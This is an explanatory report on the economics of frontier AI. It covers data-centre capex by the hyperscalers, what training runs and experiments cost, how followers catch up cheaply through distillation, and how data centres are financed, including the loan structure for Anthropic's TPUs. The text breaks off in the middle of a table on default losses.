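# The cost of frontier AI: how data-centre investment bears on safety and governance

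## How large the AI data-centre buildout is

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the specialised chips on which companies develop AI models and run them for customers. Construction sped up after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was on course to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output.

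The frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), depend on this construction and on the investors who pay for it. Much of the money is spent before there is revenue to cover it. Some people who work on AI safety expect financial pressure to make labs hurry releases or skimp on testing, while others think commercial success pays for safety work and rewards careful companies. People also disagree about whether such large and costly hardware makes AI easier for governments to oversee. These debates rely on figures for the size of the buildout, which are easy to misread.

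### Chips, buildings and power

Most of the cost of an AI data centre is servers, which hold the AI chips along with memory and ordinary processors. The chips are mainly Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), plus Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Fast networking links them so that thousands can work on one computation. The rest of the cost goes to cooling, electrical substations, fibre connections, the building and the land. "Compute" refers to both the computing work and the chips that do it. Labs use it for experiments, training runs (the computation that produces a model) and inference (running the finished model).

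Companies usually give a data centre's size in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, which makes sense because power is the scarce input. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant, and Quartz (2026) reported that the first five AI sites of that size would open in 2026. S&P Global (2026) noted that Microsoft and Amazon both described their expansion in late 2025 in gigawatts, not in servers or chips. The need for power also determines where companies build. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, they favour states such as Texas, with plentiful natural gas and lighter regulation. The same article puts 30 gigawatts at about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

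A data centre's size in gigawatts can refer to the power of its servers alone or of the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of whole-site power, so a cost per gigawatt is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. Running costs include electricity, maintenance and staff. Companies account for the two differently. A firm that pays $6 billion upfront for servers it expects to use for six years subtracts only $1 billion from its profit each year, a charge called depreciation.

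Alphabet, Google's parent company, made a profit of about $26 billion in the third quarter of 2026 even though it spent more cash than its businesses generated. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on the company's results, reports operating cash flow (cash generated before investment) of $42.3 billion. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment, so its free cash flow, the difference between the two, was minus $9.1 billion. It still made a profit partly because depreciation for the quarter was only $8.4 billion.

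### Who owns the machines and who rents them

Nvidia and other chip makers sell to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. The hyperscalers put the chips in data centres that they build themselves or lease from specialist developers. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave do much the same. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from these cloud companies, whereas Google and Meta mostly own theirs.

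The roles overlap a good deal, and frontier labs often rent compute from their competitors. Alphabet develops frontier models, rents compute to its competitor Anthropic, and now sells complete TPU systems to outside customers. Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, and still signed large deals to rent more from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. In 2026 xAI, a lab now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

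### What the four largest spenders report

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of hyperscaler spending, puts the combined capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their forecasts for the full year add up to $720–740 billion.

Both totals are consistent with what the companies reported. Alphabet's figure comes directly from its results. Xinhua reported Meta's figure in *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), and the Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported Microsoft's in *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026).

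| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion |

Amazon's $78.7 billion includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat as purchases on credit. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's call with investors, gives $75.9 billion, which lowers the four-company total to about $207 billion. The companies do not all count in the same way, so a difference of a few billion dollars in the total is not meaningful.

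Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September. The difference, $210.7 billion, is what it spent on property and equipment over that period, net of sales and incentives. That is consistent with a forecast of $220 billion for calendar 2026.

The yearly totals are plans, though, and companies revise them. In January the same four companies' forecasts came to a little over $640 billion. Between July and October, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries", as quoted by Fitzgerald. Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion in the last quarter, well above its quarterly record, to land within its own range.

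Most of this spending is for AI, but the figures don't support a precise percentage. D'Innocenzio (2026) points out in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots, semiconductors and satellites. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the third-quarter spending. (Fitzgerald puts this at 73% of Amazon's total, but the dollar figures give 65%.) Counting only the AWS portion of Amazon's spending lowers the four-company total to about $183 billion, which still includes servers for ordinary cloud customers.

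The other three companies' spending is no easier to separate. Alphabet told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex went to technical infrastructure in support of AI. Microsoft put about 75% of its spending into short-lived assets, chiefly processors, up from half the year before, and some of those processors run conventional software. Outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that about half of Meta's AI compute was used for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see and are not frontier AI.

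Growth in spending is easier to attribute to AI than total spending is. Amazon's purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion in a year, and the company says the increase "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence".

### What one gigawatt costs in a year

Epoch AI has modelled a typical American data centre with one gigawatt of server power, owned by a hyperscaler, connected to the grid and filled with Nvidia's GB200 servers. The model is simplified and does not describe an actual site. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that such a data centre would cost $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, with servers making up 60% of the total cost of ownership.

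An up-front sum and a yearly sum cannot simply be added. One has to spread the $38 billion over the years in which the assets are useful, and the simplest way is to divide. Epoch AI publishes enough of its method to work out that roughly $24 billion of the total is servers and networking and $14 billion is the building, power connections and the rest. Suppose the servers and networking last six years, the life Alphabet states for its own, and the rest lasts 20 years, which is an illustrative choice within Alphabet's range of 7 to 40. Then:

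- servers and networking: $24 billion ÷ 6 = $4.0 billion a year
- building and the rest: $14 billion ÷ 20 = $0.7 billion a year
- running costs: $0.9 billion a year

That total of $5.6 billion leaves out the return that lenders and shareholders require on money tied up in the site. Epoch AI includes this return by using a capital recovery factor, which is the yearly amount per dollar spent that repays the cost with interest over the asset's life, like a mortgage payment. Its factors are 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for the facility. The yearly capital cost is therefore about $5.8 billion for servers and networking ($24 billion × 0.24) and about $1.8 billion for the facility ($14 billion × 0.13). Running costs bring the total to $8.5 billion a year.

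Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion a year if the servers and networking last three years and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven, so whether the spending will pay off depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful.

Electricity is a small part of the cost, even though the site's size is measured in electrical power. It comes to about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the total, using Epoch AI's inputs of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers drawing 71% of their maximum power on average, and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads.

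Nearly nine-tenths of the yearly cost is fixed once the site exists. An owner who switched everything off would save at most $0.9 billion a year and still bear $7.6 billion, or about $630 million a month. These fixed costs underlie the worry that expensive hardware makes delay expensive, but the money is wasted only if the chips sit idle. A lab that postpones one model can often use its chips for another, or for customers' requests.

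### How much of the compute the frontier labs use

Frontier AI companies had less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, at least at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is the firmest, because OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. Epoch AI converted this into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick. By then, chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. New chips take time to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, which would put OpenAI's share at 10–15%.

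Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together owned around a third of the world's AI compute, but their frontier labs may have used only half of that. The five labs combined probably had less than half of the world total. The rest went to smaller developers, recommender systems, freely downloadable models, and AI for images, biology and robotics, among other things. Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data. They exclude the chips that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, which would add up to another 5% of the world total.

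The hyperscalers' $210 billion therefore does not measure what frontier labs spend or the financial pressure they face. A fall in demand for ordinary cloud computing or online advertising would hurt Amazon or Meta without directly affecting OpenAI.

Frontier labs may come to hold a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's compute and both grew at OpenAI's rate, they would hold around 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as a naïve illustration and doubts that the labs could keep up this pace, because once they use most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as the chip and construction industries do.

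### Announced, contracted and spent

The largest figures quoted for the buildout usually come from announcements. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has spoken of building tens of gigawatts, but this does not commit Meta to spending any particular sum. For comparison, OpenAI was running on less than two gigawatts at the end of 2025.

Contracts are firmer, but they run for years. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's third-quarter filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments for equipment, leases and energy, extending past 2031. That is about 21 times Alphabet's capex for the quarter. Comparing the total with other companies' quarterly spending would wrongly make Alphabet look like an extreme outlier.

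A contract also does not guarantee that the money is spent on time. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 CoreWeave cut its capex forecast for the year by roughly 40%, from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, after a data-centre developer fell behind schedule. Its customer accepted later delivery, and the contract kept its full value.

Some spending is not counted in the capex of the company that uses the data centre. Meta has promised about $8 billion, a fifth of what two projects in Louisiana and Texas are expected to cost ($41 billion). Other investors own the rest of the projects, and Meta will pay rent once the sites open in 2028 and 2029.

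Adding the different kinds of total together is worse than confusing them, because it counts the same machines several times. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show $677 billion in signed contracts with business customers, including those for office software, that it has yet to record as revenue. AWS has a comparable backlog of $578 billion. A lab's deal to rent compute is a commitment for the lab and backlog for the cloud company. The cloud company then orders chips to fulfil the deal, which adds to its own purchase commitments, and records capex when it buys them. One rack of servers can appear in all four totals, but only the capex entry means that anyone has bought it.

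## What it costs to develop a frontier model

Anthropic's share filing of October 2026 shows that the company spends about four times as much to develop new models as to run finished ones for customers. The final training run accounts for only a small part of development spending, but people often quote its cost as the cost of the whole model.

### Why labs keep buying more compute

Developing a language model begins with pretraining, in which software adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model gets better at predicting the next fragment of a text. Researchers call the size of its prediction error the loss. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as compute grows, roughly according to the formula

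loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11%, and the next 11% takes ten times as much again. Relationships of this kind, called scaling laws, let a lab forecast how much a larger run will reduce the loss before paying for it, but not which new tasks the model will be able to do. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

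Since late 2024 labs have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, software grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Generating all those attempts takes a lot of compute. OpenAI released its first models of this kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this "reasoning" training. Pretraining also improved over this period, so reinforcement learning may not account for all of the gain.

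The third reason is demand from customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, 14 times what it was a year earlier. About 80% of that revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Even so, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes this as a Jevons paradox, in which a resource gets cheaper and people use so much more of it that total spending on it rises.

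### How to estimate the cost of a training run

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) set out the standard method for calculating training costs in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They estimated how much of the hardware's value a training run uses up, then added the cost of electricity. The main input is chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run.

Consider a made-up run on 10,000 chips for 100 days, which is 24 million chip-hours. Suppose each chip costs $15,000 and the run starts a year after the developer bought it. The calculation has four steps:

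1. **Price the hardware.** Multiply the chip's price by 1.64 for the rest of the server and by 1.23 for the network that links the servers (the "23% for networking"). That gives about $30,300 per chip.
2. **Depreciate it to the start of the run.** Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses 28% of its value a year, because newer chips do more per dollar. After one year, each chip is worth about $21,900.
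3. **Charge the run for the value lost while it lasts.** The cost is the starting value × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32, where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the rate at which value is being lost at the start. This comes to 81 cents per chip-hour, or $19.4 million.
4. **Add energy.** Multiply the chip-hours by the power each chip draws, including its share of cooling and other overheads, and by the price of electricity. At one kilowatt and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $1.9 million.

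The run costs about $21 million, although the hardware cost $303 million to buy. The gap was even wider for GPT-4, the OpenAI model of 2023. Cottier and colleagues estimate that its final run used up $40 million of hardware value and energy, on machines that cost $800 million to acquire. Somebody had to finance the machines beforehand, but their purchase price is not the cost of the model, since they went on to do other work.

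A simpler method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud company. At $2 an hour, the made-up run would cost $48 million. Cottier and colleagues found that cloud-rental estimates were, on average, about twice those from the other method. They consider the rental estimates too high for most frontier models, because developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and the companies they rent from need to cover the cost of buildings and earn a profit. The actual cost for those two labs is probably between the two estimates.

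The methods agree much more closely on growth. Across 41 models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, the cost of the final run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud prices gives growth of 2.5-fold a year. Leaving out models trained on Google's TPUs raises the growth rate to about threefold a year. Google didn't sell those chips at the time, so Cottier and colleagues had to guess what they cost.

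Neither approach includes every cost. The ownership method leaves out the data-centre building, purchased training data and any interest on loans for chips.

### What the largest recent models cost

Cottier and colleagues projected from their trend that a final training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Firm figures for 2026 models are scarce, and the available estimates don't agree well.

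Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database over time, using the ownership method. By July 2026 the record had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. That is only about a doubling each year, slower than the historical trend, but the database has cost estimates for only some models and could easily be missing a more expensive run. Epoch AI gives a much faster current growth rate for training costs, 3.5-fold a year. This roughly matches its other figures, as training compute grows fivefold a year and AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year (5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4).

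The largest training run in Epoch AI's public records is the one for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula that turns such a number into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × rental price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Grok 4 would have taken about 560 million chip-hours and cost $1.1 billion, assuming a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (the figure for Nvidia's H100), 25% utilisation and a price of $2 per chip-hour. The ranges that Denain and Wu use for pretraining, 15–35% utilisation and $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour, give a cost of $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion. Because xAI owned its chips, it is reasonable to halve the central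 figure to about $560 million, which is consistent with Poleg's "hundreds of millions". Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, which would raise the cost somewhat.

Industry executives have quoted larger sums. Jeetu Patel, president of Cisco, estimates that training a frontier model costs $3–5 billion, according to *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. The article gives no method for the estimate, and Cisco sells network equipment to data centres. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected developers to spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released two months later, cost "a few $10M's to train", according to a remark by Amodei quoted by Epoch AI. His first figure was for the industry's biggest runs, so the two are consistent, but they show how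 much the cost of a frontier model can vary within one year.

Based on these figures, the largest final training runs of 2026 probably cost between several hundred million and a few billion dollars.

### Most of the money goes on experiments

Before a final training run, researchers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train models that the lab never releases. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic on the reason: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing" before making the large bet. Grok 4 may be an example of a large run made without the right algorithms. According to Transformer, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked algorithmic improvements that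 other labs had found.

Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run. Including this extra compute raised their estimate of GPT-4's hardware cost from about $40 million to $90 million. Pay for researchers and engineers, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total cost of the four models they studied in detail.

Later evidence points to much more experimentation. Denain and Wu compared total spending on research compute with the estimated cost of final runs at three companies. The figure for OpenAI is Epoch AI's own estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed their research spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu used the formula above to estimate the cost of these two developers' final runs. They included models released up to three months after the spending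 period, because developers spend the money before they release the model.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

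In each case, at most a quarter of the money went on the final training runs of released models. This total is wider than the measure Cottier and colleagues used, because it includes basic research and work on future models, but it's closer to what a lab has to pay to stay in business.

The exact shares are much less certain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's research figure covers only the compute it bought from other companies, so the true share for final runs may be lower than 12.3%. The comparison is also in dollars, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often than a well-prepared final run does.

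Running existing AI models, known as inference, has recently become a research expense, because researchers use them to help develop the next model. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI spend in a year

Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn's account of its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before going public. Serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion. Research and development therefore made up 80% of the combined spending and equalled about 60% of the company's revenue.

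The split covers one company over six months, and other labs may divide their compute differently. OpenAI, for instance, serves very many people who use ChatGPT for free. If final runs took a tenth of Anthropic's research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they would have cost about $1 billion in those six months across all the models Anthropic was training.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both rapidly increasing their spending on computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year from a higher base, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for 2026 at approximately $50 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter rate is equivalent to nearly $40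 billion a year, which is not far below OpenAI's.

### Matching a given model gets cheaper

While the cost of the best model rises, the cost of any given level of performance falls, and so do the prices customers pay for it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

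Test scores are an imperfect guide to useful work, and other researchers have found slower declines in the price of reaching a given score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this price fell five- to tenfold a year. It also found that the price of running the most advanced models rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can be true because the newest models are larger and write more before they answer.

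A company that wants to catch up cares more about the cost of developing a model than about these prices for running one. Three things lower the development cost. The most predictable is better chips, which deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year.

Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, but estimates of the rate differ enormously. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three that look similar: Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute required halves every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year), Amodei's guess of fourfold, and threefold from Gundlach and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues derived their figure from the price of running models, not the compute used to train them, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* accepts that the requirement falls several-fold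 a year but advises against trusting the specific numbers.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a far higher estimate. For each level of capability, it finds the models that successively reached that level with less training compute than any before, and fits a line through them. The average across levels depends on subjective weights. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version thought that 60-fold was an overestimate but that threefold was too low for a company catching up. That seems right, because the lower estimates mostly measure improvements in pretraining, whereas a follower can also benefit from better reinforcement learning and from copying.

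Followers usually copy by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. This gives them worked answers that they would otherwise have to buy from experts or find through reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude this way, more than two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Even at an assumed 10 cents each, those exchanges would have cost $1.3 million, about 1% of what MiniMax spends on research compute in a year. The evidence that Z.ai distilled Claude is much weaker. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web.

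Distillation still requires a training run, and it is unclear how much MiniMax gained from it. If copying saves a follower most of its experiments, final training runs should take a larger share of its research compute than they do at a leading lab. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the question open because the data cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

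### Whether leading is expensive and following cheap

Following could mean reproducing an old model or staying a fixed distance behind the newest one, and the costs are very different.

The cost of reproducing an old model falls quickly. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.49-fold, the final training run for a given capability becomes about 4.5 times cheaper each year. GPT-4's $40 million run would cost about $450,000 after three years. The largest data centres can also repeat such a run many times. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could already complete more than 20 in a month.

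A follower that wants to stay, say, six months behind has a moving target. It saves money in two ways. The model it is chasing cost less than today's frontier model, because frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, and better methods and chips have since made that model cheaper to reproduce. So, approximately:

follower's cost ÷ leader's cost = 1 ÷ (3.5 × 1.49 × yearly algorithmic gain)^(lag in years)

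The table applies this to final runs, using the low and high estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Lag behind the frontier | Follower's cost if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | Follower's cost if they improve 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40% of the leader's | 15% |
| 6½ months | 23% | 4% |
| 12 months | 6% | 0.3% |

The first two lags are realistic. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download), many of them Chinese, were four months behind the best closed ones. In October it put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model.

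Following closely is thus cheaper than leading, but a follower that keeps the same lag pays a constant fraction of the leader's cost, so its own cost also grows 3.5-fold a year. At the low estimate, a company four months behind a $1 billion run would need $400 million for its own, nearly three times what MiniMax spent on all its research compute in a year.

The Chinese companies' actual spending suggests that catching up is easier than the low estimate implies, or that they were further behind. MiniMax's and Z.ai's final runs cost roughly 6% as much as OpenAI's, and OpenAI's figure is from an earlier period, so the spending gap at any one time was wider. In the table, a share that small requires either a lag of about a year or faster algorithmic progress. Neither company's lag at the time is known precisely, and their models may have covered a narrower range of tasks.

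Roodman and Bye suggest that leading companies can charge a premium only briefly before competitors arrive. They found that the price of a new level of performance falls fastest at first, by 66% a quarter, to about 12% of the original after six months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that a lab cannot hold its market with a fixed level of capability and has to keep developing better models or compete on other services. The rapid spread of capabilities also complicates regulation.

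So far, however, followers have earned little of the revenue. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies together earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

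## How the data centres are financed

Until about 2024 the hyperscalers paid for nearly all their data centres with cash from their own operations. They now also borrow, sell shares and sign long leases. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, calculates that the yearly increase in debt at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle equalled 9% of their capex in the 2024 financial year and 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026. Their combined debt reached about $700 billion.

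Four of the five companies can easily carry this debt, since each owes roughly one year's earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) or less. Oracle owes much more relative to its earnings because it is building capacity for OpenAI. In its last financial year, it borrowed $43 billion and raised $5 billion from new shares. In July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating.

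Alphabet also raised money by selling shares. In June it announced a share sale of $84.75 billion, the largest ever by a listed company, according to FactSet. About $40 billion of that was to be sold gradually, mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, which left $44.75 billion for general purposes such as AI. Rijo reports that in the third quarter Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion, sold $12.4 billion of shares and bought none back. That was over four times its shortfall for the quarter.

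A hyperscaler can commit to 15 years of rent on a building that somebody else finances, and the commitment does not appear as debt on its balance sheet until the lease begins. FactSet puts such commitments at about $820 billion across the five companies.

### When capex overtook cash flow

In June 2026 Epoch AI predicted that the five companies' combined capex would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. It fitted a constant growth rate to each figure, using the companies' filings with the US securities regulator for the second quarter of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, through the first quarter of 2026. Capex was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%.

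At those rates, the ratio of capex to operating cash flow rises by a factor of 1.38 a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23). Extrapolating back from the point where the two are equal puts capex at about 35% of operating cash flow in spring 2023 and 85% in early 2026.

Epoch AI called this an extrapolation, not a full forecast. The crossing fell between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, depending on the start date used for the cash-flow trend, and adjusting for the seasons delayed it by about a quarter. The analysis counts only cash payments, so it leaves out equipment acquired through finance leases.

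The third-quarter results match the prediction. The free cash flow figures below cover four of the companies and come from 第一财经's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese business news report.

| Company | Predicted crossing | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | around June 2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
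| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |
| Total | | −$26.1 billion |

Oracle, the fifth company, already had negative free cash flow before June. It would have needed $26 billion of free cash flow in one quarter to bring the total back to zero, which is implausible because S&P had just downgraded it, partly for negative free cash flow.

The predictions for individual companies were less accurate. Meta crossed a year earlier than predicted, and Alphabet had its first negative quarter in the spring, three quarters earlier than its trend implied. Spending grew faster than the trend. Fitzgerald's total for the four companies, which includes some finance leases, rose 84% year on year. Alphabet's operating cash flow also fell by 13%, whereas the trend for the group implied growth of 23%.

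Some of the shortfall was temporary. Unsold TPU systems, unpaid customer bills, tax payments and similar items tied up $17.4 billion of Alphabet's cash in the quarter. Without this, Alphabet's free cash flow would have been about $8 billion, though the four-company total would still have been negative. Amazon collects much of its cash in the last quarter of the year, so the total could briefly turn positive again. Microsoft relies more than the others on finance leases, which makes its free cash flow look healthier.

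A company can have negative free cash flow and still hold large reserves. Meta, for example, still had over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). It is also creating a new class of shares that could let it raise more without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. But S&P expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to stay negative through 2027 and to recover only by 2029, so for several years their plans will depend on what investors are willing to lend.

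### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

Frontier labs have shorter track records and far less cash than hyperscalers, so lenders want more protection. The best-documented example is a $34.5 billion loan to buy more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's TPUs for Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips and supplies the racks that hold them, announced the loan with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone in June 2026 (Broadcom, 2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how the loan works.

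The borrower is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this transaction. It buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt, and the lenders can claim the racks if the rent stops. Atlas SP Partners, a unit of Apollo, owns the vehicle and put in $800 million of its own money, according to 华尔街见闻.

The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as racks arrive, and are due to have provided around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. This keeps the debt roughly in line with the equipment that secures it.

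| Class of debt | Amount | Interest rate | Does Broadcom cover losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

Banks bought the A1 debt. Insurers and similar institutions, including Apollo's Athene, bought the A2 debt. Accounts differ on whether the B debt sold at full price. 李 reports in *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户* that it sold for 98 to 99 cents on the dollar, which would make the true cost of the debt slightly higher than 8.5%.

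These terms allow a rough estimate of the rent. If the A1 debt carries 5% interest, the average rate across all three classes is about 6%. Repaying $34.5 billion at that rate in equal instalments over five years takes $8.2 billion a year. Anthropic's rent may be lower, because the lenders expect the racks to have some value left at the end. Anthropic can use the chips without first raising $35 billion, but it takes on a large fixed bill on top of its other commitments.

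### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

Broadcom has promised to cover losses on the A1 and A2 debt, an arrangement known as a backstop. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, according to its quarterly filing. Money from a sale goes to the A1 and A2 lenders first. If it does not repay them in full, Broadcom makes up the difference. Any money left over goes to the B lenders, then to Atlas.

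If Anthropic stopped paying when the vehicle owed $24 billion on the A1 and A2 debt together and $4.5 billion on the B debt, the losses would depend on the price of second-hand TPU racks.

| Racks sell for | Atlas loses | B lenders lose | Broadcom pays | A1 and A2 lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
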